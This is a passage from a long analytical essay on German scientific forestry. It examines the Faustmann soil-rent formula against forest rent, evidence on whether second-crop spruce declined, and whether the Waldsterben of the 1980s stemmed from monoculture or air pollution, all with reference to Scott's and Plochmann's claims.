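The formula uses the same V(T) for every crop, so anyone using it assumes that the soil will be as good for the tenth crop as for the first. They could instead enter a different volume for each rotation. How much difference would an honest forecast of decline have made?

If the first crop grows as before and every later crop yields a quarter less, which is about the middle of Plochmann's range, each later felling in a 60-year rotation brings in 15,000 euros instead of 20,000. The owner first loses 5,000 euros in year 120. At 3 percent interest, that loss is worth only about 144 euros today, and all later losses add about 29 more. The land value therefore drops by about 173 euros, or a tenth, from 1,680 to about 1,506. The best of the four rotations is still 60 years.

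An owner who wanted to maximize soil rent and knew all this in advance would pay at most 173 euros per hectare to prevent the decline, less than a tenth of what he spends on planting. By that standard, he might reasonably let the soil get worse.

The person who holds the land sixty years later sees a much bigger loss. The first crop is gone and every future crop will be poor, so the bare land is worth about 660 euros to him instead of 1,680. Both calculations are correct and count the same loss, but that loss is twice as far in the future for the first owner.

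Once the poorer crops arrive, forest rent falls by more than a quarter, from 300 euros a year to about 217 on a 60-year rotation and from 325 to about 238 on an 80-year rotation. Hartig's measure, the constant volume of wood, falls by exactly a quarter. So anyone who says the foresters failed because the second crop shrank is judging them by yearly wood or yearly income. The smaller crop was only a minor loss in soil rent, as calculated at the time of planting.

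### Soil rent against forest rent

Others had Faustmann's idea before he did. Viitala (2016), in *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought*, finds the essential content of the formula in a 1730 manual that the English surveyor John Richards wrote for land stewards. In the German states, the official and professor Georg Heinrich Zincke proposed in 1755 that a forest's value depended on its future income. Hossfeld applied what is now called the Faustmann formula in 1805, and Gottlob König, from 1813, worked out the most profitable age for felling.

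Faustmann was only partly responsible for turning his formula into a felling rule. Helmedag notes that in his famous article, Faustmann took the felling age as given. In another article that year, which Viitala discusses, Faustmann showed how to find the most profitable felling age, but without explicitly counting the value of the land.

Max Robert Pressler, who taught at the Saxon forestry academy in Tharandt, campaigned for the calculation from 1859, arguing that foresters should choose the rotation that gave the land its highest value. Johann Friedrich Judeich, the academy's director, built the idea into forest planning by deciding stand by stand whether the trees were still gaining enough value to be worth keeping.

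Most foresters objected, and some of their objections were weak. One was that a normal forest involves no waiting. Each year the owner sells timber from the oldest hectare and pays for planting out of the proceeds, so compound interest seems irrelevant. Another was that German foresters had never started from bare land. They had inherited standing forests for free from earlier generations or nature.

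One reply to both is that the standing trees are worth money whether or not anyone paid for them. In the example above, moving a normal forest from a 60-year to an 80-year rotation means holding roughly 80 cubic metres more timber per hectare. At 50 euros per cubic metre, the owner could have sold that timber for about 4,000 euros. His forest rent rises from 300 to 325 euros, so he earns 25 euros a year on 4,000, or about 0.6 percent. The forest rent calculation leaves out the 4,000 euros, which has the same effect as setting the interest rate at zero. Möhring (2001) makes the same criticism in *The German struggle between the 'Bodenreinertragslehre' (land rent theory) and 'Waldreinertragslehre'*, though he also thinks forest rent seemed the more suitable guide for foresters who already had forests to look after.

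Economists still disagree somewhat about which rotation is best. Helmedag defends the forest rent rotation, which he traces to a decree of the Austrian emperor Joseph II in 1788. He argues that it gives a timber company with stands of every age (a "normal forest") its highest permanent yearly surplus, while the rule economists derived from Faustmann only maximizes the price of empty land. In his invented example, the forest rent rule brings in about 169 a year and the Faustmann rule 166. Viitala, whose dissertation includes a paper on this question written with Olli Tahvonen, concludes that the standard Faustmann model holds for a normal forest too. Viitala's conclusion is more convincing. Helmedag compares two existing forests, and the one with older trees contains more capital, so a fair comparison has to charge the owner for that extra timber.

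The better objections were about whose interests should count. Bernhard Fernow, a Prussian-born forester who made his career in North America, wrote in 1902 that the state "becomes the guardian of its future members." A private owner may care little about what happens in 120 years, but a state that expects to exist then can reasonably give it more weight. Many foresters accepted charging interest but used a special low rate of around 3 percent for forestry. They pointed out that land does not wear out as machines do, and that much of the forest belonged to states and towns, which ran it partly as a public service. Sceptics have suspected that foresters chose the low rate because much forestry with long rotations would be unprofitable at ordinary market rates.

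Maximizing soil rent also threatened the stock of old timber. A forester who shortened the rotation from 80 years to 60 could sell a lot of mature wood at once, but the forest would hold less timber from then on. Möhring reports that applying the theory would have meant shorter rotations and less standing timber than was usual, and that it clashed with sustained yield, by then the central idea of German forestry. Pressler's opponents could fairly say that sustained yield existed to stop treasuries from selling off old timber in this way.

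In 1823, well before Faustmann, Friedrich Wilhelm Leopold Pfeil, a leading figure in Prussian forestry, recommended felling trees at the age that gave the land its highest value. He eventually turned against the idea. According to Viitala, his later view, that yearly net income is what matters, was dominant among forestry scholars and professionals for more than a hundred years.

Forestry writers usually name Saxony as the state that came closest to managing by soil rent, and associate Prussia and Bavaria with forest rent. These labels describe official doctrine and may not fit what each district did, so the length of rotations is better evidence. In the late 1960s, Plochmann gave rotations of 80 to 120 years for West German spruce and pine, well beyond what a soil rent calculation at 3 percent would normally recommend. Owners in other countries still reason as the forest rent school did.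 *The estate owner's approach to forest economics*, an article on the US Forest Service's research site, coins the term "estate owner's method" for a version in which the owner compares only present costs and revenue and treats past investments as already spent.

### Which goal planted the conifers?

The shift from broadleaf trees to conifers began before the Faustmann formula was published, so the formula cannot explain why foresters started planting spruce. Berg's book on conifers displacing the broadleaf forests of northern Germany came out in 1844, five years before Faustmann's article and fifteen before Pressler's campaign. The foresters who began the shift were trying to achieve Hartig's constant volume of wood, give the treasury a dependable income, and get trees of any kind to grow on worn-out land.

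Soil rent may later have encouraged spruce planting, above all in Saxony, because it favors species that are ready to fell early. But its influence is hard to separate from that of the older measures, which also favored spruce. Spruce grew quickly and its wood sold, so foresters who cared about volume, yearly income or the return on land could all recommend planting it on the same hillside, though they would have disagreed about when to cut it down.

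## Did spruce grow worse in the second generation?

Some second crops of spruce did grow worse than the first. But the losses foresters documented in Europe were local and occurred mostly on wet clay, on land that never suited spruce, or where farmers had raked away the litter. Since about 1950, spruce in much of Europe has grown faster than foresters predicted in their tables. Scott's story depends on a general decline caused by simplifying the forest, and the only figure he gives for it is Plochmann's loss of 20 to 30 percent.

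### The inquiry in Saxony

Saxony was a likely place to notice a bad second crop, because its foresters had come closer than most to managing by soil rent, which calls for early felling. By the 1920s, parts of its state forests were growing their second or third crop of spruce. The Saxon finance ministry commissioned the forester Eilhard Wiedemann to study the problem. He published the study in 1923, and a second edition, *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*, followed in 1925.

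The title means "decline of increment and stagnation of growth in spruce at the middle and lower altitudes", so it limits the claim. Spruce in this part of Europe grows naturally in the mountains, and Wiedemann studied lower land, which is warmer and drier. Stagnation is also different from a poor second crop. A stand can almost stop growing for some years after a drought or insect attack and then recover, and this can happen to a first crop as easily as to a second.

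Julian Evans, a British forestry professor, has reviewed the evidence on successive tree crops several times. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, writes that "significant areas" of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Researchers blamed insects that ate the needles, air pollution, monoculture and the intensive style of forestry. Evans thinks it is now clear that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites that did not suit it. (He places all this in "lower Saxony", which is a different region in the northwest. He may have run together the state of Saxony and the lower altitudes in Wiedemann's title.)

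Evans does not say what share of Saxony's spruce did badly, and "significant areas" could mean a tenth of the stands or half of them. In *Evidence of productivity changes*, a longer review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, he writes that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. He also warns that people have mostly compared rotations because they were already worried about yields, so the older literature may be biased toward places with problems. Wiedemann's study seems to be an example, since its subject was the decline itself.

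### How one or two site classes become 20 to 30 percent

Plochmann described the loss as a drop of one or two site classes. The amount of wood lost depends on how far apart the classes are and which class the stand started in.

Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, reports that foresters in South Australia sorted pine plantation land into seven classes, from 1,500 cubic metres of wood per hectare over fifty years down to 400. If the classes are evenly spaced, each yields about 183 cubic metres less than the one above it. A stand that fell from the best class to the second would then yield 12 percent less wood, while a stand that fell from the sixth class to the seventh would yield 31 percent less. A stand that started in the third class would yield 16 percent less if it dropped one class and 32 percent less if it dropped two.

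Plochmann's 20 to 30 percent is a reasonable but rounded translation of "one or two site classes". On an evenly spaced scale, a drop of two classes means losing twice as much wood as a drop of one, so if one class meant a 20 percent loss, two would mean 40.

His "two or three generations" is also hard to take literally. If foresters planted a stand of spruce in 1790, which is early, its third crop on an 80-year rotation would have been 18 years old when he wrote in 1968. On a 120-year rotation, its second crop would have been 58. Almost nobody could have compared a complete third crop with a first, so for most stands a loss over three generations had to be partly a forecast from young trees.

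### The soil-capital hypothesis

Plochmann and Scott blame the loss of soil capital, the root channels and mild humus that the first spruces inherited from the old forest.

Plochmann's account of the humus relies on spruce needles rotting slowly. Needles from a dense stand might do so because a tree withdraws some of their nutrients before dropping them. In planted ponderosa pine in California, Powers found that trees withdrew about 60 percent of the nitrogen once their crowns covered 90 percent of the ground, and that much of what remained was in compounds that microbes have trouble breaking down. The litter was richer when the canopy was more open. If spruce behaves the same way, the closed, even-aged stands that foresters liked would drop some of the poorest litter, and thinning them would improve it.

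The same recycling weakens Scott's comparison with mining. After the crowns close, a plantation meets half to two thirds of its yearly need for nitrogen and phosphorus from its own old needles, though not its need for calcium. A stand felled at 100 years has therefore taken much less from the soil than its yearly needs suggest. Most of a tree's nutrients are in its needles, twigs and bark rather than its trunk wood, so the loss from the soil depends heavily on whether people also remove the branches and litter.

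The explanation based on root channels has better support. Powers describes how "spruce sickness" worked, drawing on German research from 1939 and a 1961 Danish study in which Holmsgaard and two colleagues examined the soil, growth and health of first- and second-generation spruce in northern Zealand. On badly drained lowland with heavy clay, the root channels left by the old broadleaf forest gradually clogged. Water then stood in the soil during the wet season and kept the spruce roots near the surface, which became the driest layer in a drought. On better-drained land, the sickness either did not appear or appeared only where earlier use had already degraded the soil.

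Plochmann and Powers give nearly the same account of the roots, but they disagree about how much of Germany it applies to. Scott's explanation holds up well on the wet clay. The first crop there benefited from something the old forest had left behind, which no yield table recorded and which was mostly gone by the second crop.

Powers nevertheless draws a different conclusion, calling the mistake "off-site planting", or putting a species where it does not belong. If he is right, foresters can keep growing pure spruce on well-drained soil and need only avoid planting it on clay. If monoculture itself was the cause, every pure stand is at risk and second crops should have failed on good soils too, but the evidence from those soils is mostly against this.

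### Drought, raking and farming

Spruce needs a steady water supply, even in wet mountains. Spiecker's *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* reports 39 years of growth on nine permanent spruce plots in the northern Black Forest. The trees added less than 10 cubic metres per hectare in 1948 and more than 20 in 1971. Spiecker calculated a drought index by subtracting the water that could have evaporated in each growing season's heat from that season's rainfall. He combined the results for five years, because a dry summer affects growth for several years afterwards. The index accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in growth. The growth of 66 other spruces in the southern Black Forest followed the same index for 90 years.

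These swings are larger than the whole loss Plochmann described. If a forester measured the first crop in a run of wet years and the second in a run of dry ones, he could easily find a 20 percent drop on unchanged soil. Severe droughts hit Central Europe in 1911 and 1921, shortly before Wiedemann published, so drought plausibly caused at least some of the stagnation he was studying.

Long slumps in growth also happen in broadleaf stands. Spiecker shows four beech plots in the Swabian Alb, a range of hills in southwestern Germany, where growth dropped in 1934 and stayed low for 25 years before rising strongly. Growth slumped in all four at the same time, although foresters had thinned them differently. A forester who saw the same slump in second-crop spruce might well have blamed the spruce needles.

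Litter raking and farming could degrade the soil even without spruce. Powers cites Stone's 1975 review of the European research. Stone concluded that the reported declines were often more mythical than real, and that the second generation generally grew better where foresters had kept detailed records. Where it did grow worse, he blamed farming between tree crops, decades of litter gathering, and soil differences left by how people had used the land before it was forest.

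If villagers raked the litter from under the first spruce crop, the second crop started on poorer soil regardless of what the spruce did to it. The villagers would then share the blame with the foresters, who were trying to stop the raking. This would weaken the claim that uniform planting ruined the soil, though it would not make the foresters' treatment of the villagers any fairer.

If spruce monoculture was using up the soil, each crop should grow worse than the one before, but if litter raking was to blame, growth should recover once farmers had artificial fertilizer and stopped raking. In the FAO review, Evans lists the end of litter raking among the likely reasons why European forests now grow faster.

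### Comparing one generation with the next

Two crops of trees are hard to compare fairly because they usually grow at least sixty years apart. A forester can measure both crops on the same plot, but the weather, the air and the seedlings will have changed. Alternatively, the forester can compare a first-generation stand and a second-generation stand of the same age in the same year. These stands have had the same weather, but they grow on different land, and one of them may be on an old pasture or field.

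Evans adds that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next, that they change how they measure, and that they often fail to note exactly where a plot was. He counts only four major studies worldwide that give information on successive rotations.

In one of the better European comparisons, from southwestern Sweden, the second generation of spruce produced 40 percent more wood over its first forty years than the first generation had, and its dominant trees were about 20 percent taller at age 40. Foresters there had set up permanent plots to compare kinds of management, and they measured them at short intervals. The data cover 22 sets of measurements from the first generation, which grew mainly between 1880 and 1919, and 17 from the second, which grew mainly between 1950 and 1989. A switch from farmland cannot explain the difference, because all the plots lie within about 100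 hectares of very uniform land that had been forest for hundreds of years.

In Britain, according to Evans, most second crops grow as well as the first or better. In the uplands, the first crop of Sitka spruce, an American species, needed phosphate fertilizer to get established, but the second has not. This does not show that spruce leaves the soil unchanged. Powers explains that phosphate hardly moves in the soil and that trees reuse it efficiently, so one dose can last into the next rotation. The second crop therefore benefited from fertilizer given to the first, just as the first spruces in Germany benefited from what the beech had left.

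Röhle (1997), in *Änderung von Bonität und Ertragsniveau in südbayerischen Fichtenbeständen*, compared young stands at two places in southern Bavaria with stands that had grown on the same kind of site about a century earlier. At Sachsenried, the earlier stand held 180 cubic metres per hectare at age 33, in 1882, while the later one held 339 at age 29, in 1992. At Kaufbeuren, the later stand held 341 cubic metres per hectare at age 25, almost as much as the 356 the earlier one held at 32.

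These volumes probably overstate the gain at Sachsenried. The earlier stand was very crowded, with 7,428 trees per hectare against 4,708 in the later one, and its average trunk was only 8.6 centimetres thick. German volume figures normally count only wood at least 7 centimetres thick, so they leave out much of the wood in such a stand. The later stand is ahead by 88 percent in volume but by 37 percent in the total cross-section of its trunks. Röhle agrees that wider spacing explains why the average tree was thicker, but he does not think it can explain the rest.

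Height is a safer guide, because crowding affects it less. The tallest trees at Kaufbeuren reached 17.1 metres at age 25, while those in the earlier stand took until age 32. But Röhle compared only two pairs of young stands, on some of the best spruce land in Germany. The earlier stands may not have been the first spruce crop on their ground, so the comparisons test whether growth fell from one generation to the next, not specifically from the first to the second.

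Evans reports local declines in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Landes, a region of pine plantations in southwestern France, but he does not find their extent or size alarming. There are clearer cases outside Europe, especially in South Australia's pines, where the second crop grew about 30 percent less than the first. Foresters later corrected the problem.

Plochmann's figure is therefore best read as an estimate for bad cases, such as spruce on wet clay or heavily raked land. He called the drop "frequently observed", which may well have been true of the stands that foresters worried about and discussed. But the measured comparisons do not support the claim that the typical second crop lost 20 to 30 percent. Scott does not make this distinction, so anyone who takes the figure from his book will probably assume it describes German forests in general.

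### Spruce that outgrew the tables

Röhle's main evidence comes from 27 plots on very productive land in southern Bavaria. Foresters had set them up more than a century earlier and measured some of them until 1990. From 1880 to about 1950, the yearly height growth of the tallest trees stayed within 25 percent of the yield table. It then rose well above the table, reaching 129 to 314 percent of the expected rate by 1990. The extreme case was a 143-year-old stand at Denklingen, where the tallest trees were still growing 14 centimetres a year, compared with 4.5 in the table.

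He then estimated how much the site class had risen, using each stand's class in 1920, its age and the calendar year. A stand 100 years old in 1990 had gained 2.24 classes between 1920 and 1995, and one 140 years old had gained 2.67. The rise sped up from between 0.10 and 0.16 of a class in the 1920s to about half a class in the 1980s.

Röhle's classes are much smaller than the ones Plochmann had in mind. The Bavarian table that Röhle used grades land by the height in metres that the tallest trees reach at 100 years, so one class is one metre. The older German tables divided spruce land into about five classes, several metres apart. Röhle's rise of two to three classes therefore probably equals less than one of Plochmann's. Some other plots changed more, including one Röhle cites in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg that rose from class 28 to class 38.

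Spiecker found the same pattern in Baden-Württemberg. Growth on old spruce plots rose with age when foresters expected it to fall, although it dropped sharply after droughts.

Yield tables could not have predicted the improvement after 1950, because they assume that a site stays the same. A forester who grades a 40-year-old stand from such a table will now tend to underestimate how much wood it will hold at 100. The same assumption could also hide a decline in the soil. In *Wo steht die Waldwachstumsforschung heute?*, a paper on the state of his field, Pretzsch (1997) wrote that researchers had traditionally pictured the forest as a single layer of one species on an unchanging site, and had cared mainly about wood. He called this way of thinking a dead end. His complaint is close to Scott's, even though wood volumes were turning out higher than the tables predicted.

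Several things probably made the trees grow faster. Röhle names the climate, carbon dioxide and nitrogen in the air as the main suspected causes, but says that growth measurements alone cannot separate their effects. Nitrogen is a plausible cause because it is a fertilizer. Engines, power stations and farms release nitrogen compounds into the air, and rain carries them down to the forest. Evans gives a figure of up to 30 kilograms per hectare a year at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Powers puts a normal forest fertilizer dose at 100 to 300 kilograms per hectare, so a forest that received 30 kilograms a year would get a full dose every three to ten years.

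Warmer weather can lengthen the growing season, and trees make wood from carbon dioxide. Evans also mentions better planting stock. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues use long-term experiments and tree cores to attribute the changes in European growth to deposition from the air and climate change rather than to forest management. They also find that some regions depart from the general trend because of drought, acid rain or ozone.

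### Could faster growth hide damaged soil?

Faster growth does not prove that the soil was unharmed. Suppose that nitrogen, warmth and better seedlings would have made the second crop produce 60 percent more wood than the first on undamaged soil, but that the first crop had damaged the soil enough to reduce that yield by a quarter. The second crop would then hold 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2 times as much wood as the first, so a forester would record a 20 percent gain despite the damage.

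The size of the loss that could be hidden in this way depends on how much growth rose. On the Swedish plots, the second generation produced 40 percent more, so a hidden loss of a quarter would require other changes to have improved growth by 87 percent. This is possible, but it would be a large effect for nitrogen and better seedlings. A hidden loss of a tenth would require an improvement of 56 percent, which is easier to believe. The Swedish data therefore make a loss as large as Plochmann's unlikely on that land, but they cannot rule out a smaller one.

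The records are strong evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which simplified German forests produced less wood with each crop. They do not show that pure spruce was the best use of the land, which would take a comparison with mixed stands growing at the same time. They also give little reason to credit the early foresters with the later gains. Someone who planted spruce in 1850 and expected the next crop to match it may have been right, but partly because of nitrogen from engines invented later.

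## Was the Waldsterben of the 1980s caused by monoculture?

Monoculture was not the main cause of *Waldsterben*, though it made some of the damage worse. Germans took up the word in the early 1980s for tree damage that scientists blamed on air pollution. They saw this damage in mixed woods and in beeches and oaks, as well as in planted spruce. Scott writes that the word entered German to describe the worst cases of decline in pure conifer stands. But Plochmann, whom he cites for that decline, published his booklet in 1968, more than ten years before the word caught on.

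### How the word arose

Germans were arguing about smoke damage to trees long before the 1980s. *Beschädigte Vegetation und sterbender Wald* (Bemmann 2012) follows the debate from 1893 to 1970, as a mainly economic worry grew into an environmental problem for society at large. Around 1900, sulphurous smoke killed or badly damaged conifers over several thousand square kilometres around the Ruhr, Germany's largest industrial region.

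The alarm of the 1980s began with the silver fir, in places people thought had clean air. The first article in Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) quotes Karl Scheffold, a chief forester in the Black Forest, who had noticed the crowns of 200-year-old firs thinning about ten years earlier. In Lower Bavaria, firs were also withering in a model mixed forest whose owner refused to use toxic chemicals. Firs usually made up less than a tenth of the trees in south German mountain forests, so most of them probably grew among other species.

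In 1980 the Munich forest botanist Peter Schütt published an article on *Tannensterben*, the death of the firs. A year later he asked whether a *Fichtensterben*, a death of the spruces, would follow. The word *Waldsterben* extended the pattern to the whole forest. Otto Kandler, a Munich botany professor who became one of the main sceptics, traces the alarm in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* to claims by Schütt and by Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen. *Waldsterben (Forest Dieback) in the 1980s*, an entry in the online history of Europe EGO, connects the word with acid rain.

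### Ulrich's hypothesis

Ulrich had run long-term experiments in the Solling, a range of hills in northern Germany. According to *Acid rain and air pollution*, a review of fifty years of research and policy, he concluded that pollutants had seriously changed the soil there, and in 1980 he warned that they threatened forests across Europe.

1. Power stations, refineries and vehicles give off sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and farm animals give off ammonia. The sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which reach the forest in rain and fog. Gas and dust also settle directly on the trees.
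2. At first the soil neutralizes the acid. Clay and humus hold calcium and magnesium loosely on their surfaces, and hydrogen from the acid takes their place. Water then carries the calcium and magnesium down beyond the roots.
3. Once most of this reserve has gone, the acid starts to dissolve aluminium out of the soil's minerals. Soil contains a great deal of aluminium, which does no harm while it stays locked in the minerals.
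4. Dissolved aluminium stunts the fine roots and keeps them from taking up calcium and magnesium.
5. The tree gets too little water and food, its needles turn yellow and drop, and a drought, frost or storm finishes it off.

Godbold, Fritz and Hüttermann, in *Aluminum toxicity and forest decline*, tested the fourth step on spruce seedlings in a nutrient solution. High doses of aluminium drastically slowed root growth. After 35 days at a somewhat lower dose, the needles were on the edge of magnesium deficiency. Aluminium also cut the roots' uptake of calcium by 77 to 92 percent. Roots from declining spruce stands in the Solling had a similar distribution of aluminium, magnesium and calcium. This makes the step plausible, but the seedlings grew without soil, where humus can bind some of the aluminium before it harms a root. The experiment also could not show how many forests were dying this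 way.

### What people forecast

Ulrich told Der Spiegel in 1981 that "the first great forests" would die within five years and that nobody could save them. The magazine reported that the rain had become more than ten times as acidic in 16 years, but it was comparing a single Black Forest station in 1965 with the average for all of West Germany. In April 1982 a newspaper ran the headline *Ten billion dying trees*, which was about the number of spruces in the whole country.

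In 1983 the German Board of Forest Economy predicted that forest owners would have to cut an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber the next year, about a fifth of the annual harvest. A study for the Federal Environment Agency included two damage scenarios, in which the volume of spruce would already be 20 or 24 percent below normal by 1990.

Yield scientists in Munich were more cautious in their forecasts. Franz (1989), in *Veränderung der Produktionsbedingungen*, calculated three courses the disease might take in Bavaria, which would leave the standing volume of spruce in 2005 8, 13 or 27 percent lower than in a healthy forest. Even in the worst case, Franz did not expect the forest to collapse across the state.

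### What the crown surveys found

From 1984, West German foresters surveyed plots on a regular grid across the whole country every year, judging by eye how much of its foliage each tree was missing. A tree missing up to 10 percent counted as healthy, one missing 11 to 25 percent as slightly damaged, and one missing more than 25 percent as clearly damaged. The choice of threshold greatly affected the headlines. In Bavaria, an average of 64 percent of the forest was damaged from 1984 to 1992 if slight damage counted, and 25 percent if it did not.

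The surveys up to 1993 show no steep rise in damage. Kandler's *Vierzehn Jahre Waldschadensdiskussion* (1994) reports that damage rose and fell differently in each region and species, and that tree deaths did not increase. Owners did not have to cut much extra timber until storms hit in 1990. Conifers were slightly less damaged in 1993 than in 1984, while beech and oak got worse and overtook the conifers around 1987. Kandler uses this reversal against the pollution theory, since the trees' sensitivity to pollutants had not changed. The reversal is at least as strong an argument against blaming spruce monoculture.

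Growth did not collapse either. In the hills south and east of the Ruhr, 260 spruces grew very thin rings in the dry mid-1970s, but their rings from 1983 to 1988 were 10 percent wider than expected. Inventories of Bavaria's state and municipal forests showed 3 percent more growth in 1986–1990 than in the previous period. That is closer to Franz's mildest scenario than to his worst, and it agrees with the long records of spruce growing faster than the yield tables predicted.

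Drought, insects, root rot and polluted air can all thin a tree's crown, so thinning alone doesn't identify the cause. Nobody had surveyed crowns in this way before the 1980s, so there was no earlier level to compare with. Swiss researchers used old postcards to estimate one. Between 16 and 41 percent of the spruces on cards from the early twentieth century had clearly damaged crowns, against 16 to 21 percent on recent cards. Postcard photographers did not choose trees at random, but the result strongly suggests that thin crowns were not new.

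Kandler went further and argued that air pollution was probably not a significant contributor to the new damage in West Germany. His evidence for this is weaker. He cites a study that found no link between crown damage at 7,016 sites and recorded pollution, but only about 100 stations measured the pollution, or one for every 70 sites. Such coarse data could easily hide a real effect. The same study did find that crowns were thinnest on calcium-rich soils and fullest on acid ones, the opposite of what Ulrich's hypothesis predicts.

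*A chronology of global air quality* finds no consensus among specialists on how much each pollutant contributed, but Wellbrock and Bolte (2019) assume that pollution significantly affected the forests when they present the national monitoring results in *Status and Dynamics of Forests in Germany*.

### The damage that was real

In 1984 about 60 percent of the young spruces at Spiegelhütte, in the Bavarian Forest, had yellow needles and a marked magnesium deficiency. Ulrich's hypothesis would explain this, since acid washes magnesium out of the soil and aluminium keeps roots from absorbing what is left. But few of the trees died, and most began to turn green again in 1985 or 1986, although nobody had fertilized them and the pollution had not changed. Kandler suspects a fungus that rotted the roots for a few years on soil already poor in magnesium. This explains the recovery better, though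 it was still a hypothesis when he wrote.

Large forests did die in the Ore Mountains, on the border between Saxony and what is now the Czech Republic, where power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. On the Czech side about 40,000 hectares, mostly of spruce, died or had to be felled, according to Hruška, Oulehle and colleagues (2023), in *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification*. They took cores from surviving spruces and compared the yearly ring widths with records of the air and soil. The rings narrowed in the 1970s and widened again in the 1990s, closely following the rise and fall of sulphur dioxide in the air. Changes in soil chemistry could not explain the pattern. Stands that foresters had limed three times to counter the acid recovered no better than an unlimed one.

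The gas and acid seem to have harmed the trees mainly by injuring their needles directly, and much less by slowly poisoning their roots. Hruška and colleagues could sample only surviving stands, and the trees that died may have stood on worse soil. Still, this is the clearest case of forest death in the region, and foresters had known about this kind of damage since the nineteenth century. Kandler complains that the press regularly printed photographs of the dead trees on the Ore Mountain ridge as typical pictures of *Waldsterben*, although experts had identified the cause there as ordinary smoke damage.

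### Did cleaner air save the forests?

Defenders of the alarm can reply that the forests survived because governments acted on the warnings. West German power stations began removing sulphur from their smoke in 1983, and a group of European countries agreed to cut their emissions by 30 percent. *Acid rain and air pollution* credits the concern over forests with helping bring about that agreement, though it also calls the alarms "often exaggerated".

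The reply is right for the Ore Mountains, because the spruces there recovered as the sulphur dioxide disappeared. It is also right around the Ruhr, where conifers and lichens returned to places where they had been missing for almost a century. Sulphur dioxide there fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 in the late 1980s. Much of that fall came before 1983, from cleaner fuels, better equipment and taller chimneys, which spread the gas over places like the Black Forest instead.

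For Germany's forests in general, the reply is less convincing. Ulrich's five years were too short for the new filters to make much difference, and the soils he worried about have hardly recovered. At an unlimed site in the Ore Mountains, 20 to 40 centimetres down, Hruška and colleagues found that calcium, magnesium and similar elements filled 6 percent of the soil's capacity to hold nutrients in 1994 and only 3 percent in 2018. If soil that acid were enough to kill spruce, the stand should be dying, but its growth has recovered.

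Another few decades of acid might have damaged the soil more than the trees could tolerate, but nobody can test that now. Novotný, Fadrhonsová and Šrámek (2024), in *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains*, found that young spruces on twenty plots had lost a median of more than 40 percent of their needles in the late 1990s and only about 20 percent in the last decade. Yet the needles now contain less phosphorus, potassium and calcium than before, which the researchers see as a risk for the future. Ulrich may therefore have been right that acid does lasting harm to soil but wrong about how quickly trees die of it.

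The case that liming saved the trees is even weaker. In Bavaria, researchers limed one plot of an 80-year-old spruce stand and watered another with acid for six years. Compared with the crowns on an untreated plot, those on the acid plot were slightly better after eight years and those on the limed plot were slightly worse.

### How spruce made the pollution worse

Replacing beech with spruce increased the acid that reached the soil. A spruce keeps its needles all winter, when people burn the most coal. The needles catch gas, dust and fog, and rain washes what they catch to the ground. At one plot in the Ore Mountains, Novotný and colleagues report 190 kilograms of sulphur per hectare under mature spruce in 1979, while open ground nearby received about 40 a year at the start of the 1980s. After foresters felled the dying stand, the load there dropped to about 50. A beech wood would also have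 caught some sulphur, so the difference between spruce and beech was smaller than that between spruce and open ground.

The extra sulphur that reaches the soil under trees depends on polluted air. From 2018 to 2022, the soil under the trees at that site received 2.9 to 4.0 kilograms of sulphur a year, nearly the same as the 2.5 to 3.3 kilograms that open ground received.

Spruce also acidifies soil without pollution from power stations, through the raw humus that Plochmann described. *Preliminary Effects of Fertilization on Ecochemical Soil Condition in Mature Spruce Stands*, a study of dying spruce in the Polish Beskid mountains, lists pure spruce stands, air pollution and the tree's effect on the soil as pressures that add to one another.

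Conifers are more sensitive to sulphur dioxide than most broadleaf trees. When smoke killed the conifers around the Ruhr, the broadleaf woods grew more slowly but survived. Foresters who had planted conifers there lost more than they would have with beech. These losses came more from choosing conifers than from growing a single species, since a mixture of spruce and fir would also have suffered.

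### Scott's story without the forest death

Scott introduces *Waldsterben* directly after Plochmann's percentage for the lost growth, so a reader naturally takes it as the name for an extreme form of the same loss. The two may have become linked because Scott took Plochmann's words from a 1988 book, published when *Waldsterben* was still a familiar topic, but this is a guess. Retellings that keep the word but drop the percentage make the mistake worse, because they suggest that the forest died when it actually grew more slowly on some sites. The famous photographs from the Ore Mountains don't illustrate this loss, since pollution from power stations killed those trees.

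Foresters were already describing poor growth in conifers in the 1920s. Wiedemann called it *Wuchsstockungen* and predicted that spruce growth in Saxony would fall by 20 percent. According to Kandler, foresters at the time thought that pure stands of spruce and pine, litter raking and grazing had ruined the soil, and that dry years set off the worst episodes. They disagreed about how much each practice contributed. In 1920 Rebel, a former head of the Bavarian forest administration, put the timber lost to litter raking alone at 20 to 30 percent, the same range that Plochmann later gave for pure spruce.

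Correcting the word does not affect Scott's claim about the second crop, which depends on the growth records. It also does not affect his claim that uniform stands are more exposed to storms and insects, and the drought and bark beetles after 2018 were a far more severe test of that claim. The pollution damage gives him some support, because smoke did the most harm to the conifers that foresters preferred for their yield. By 1981 forestry officials no longer allowed anyone to plant spruce or fir in the heart of the Ruhr.

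## Did scientific forestry fail at its own goal or only at goals it left out?

Up to 2018, German foresters mostly reached their goal if that goal was to produce wood. On many sites, pure spruce produced more than a mixed stand would have. If the goal was money, their success is less certain, because storms and insects cut owners' profits much more than the harvest. The foresters failed most clearly at things their plans left out, such as grazing, soil and wildlife. They knew about some of these losses when they planted, but others became clear only decades later.

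To judge the choice of pure spruce, foresters need to compare it with beech and with a mixture of the two grown on the same kind of land at the same time.

### Pure spruce against spruce with beech

Foresters disagreed about mixed stands long before anyone had measurements. Hartig thought conifers crowd out broadleaf trees and that each hinders the other. In 1804 he recommended converting mixtures of the two into pure stands "as soon as circumstances permit." In 1828 Cotta called the urge to plant pure stands everywhere an old and very harmful prejudice. He argued that species use resources differently, so they should grow better together, and that storms and insects do less damage in mixed stands.

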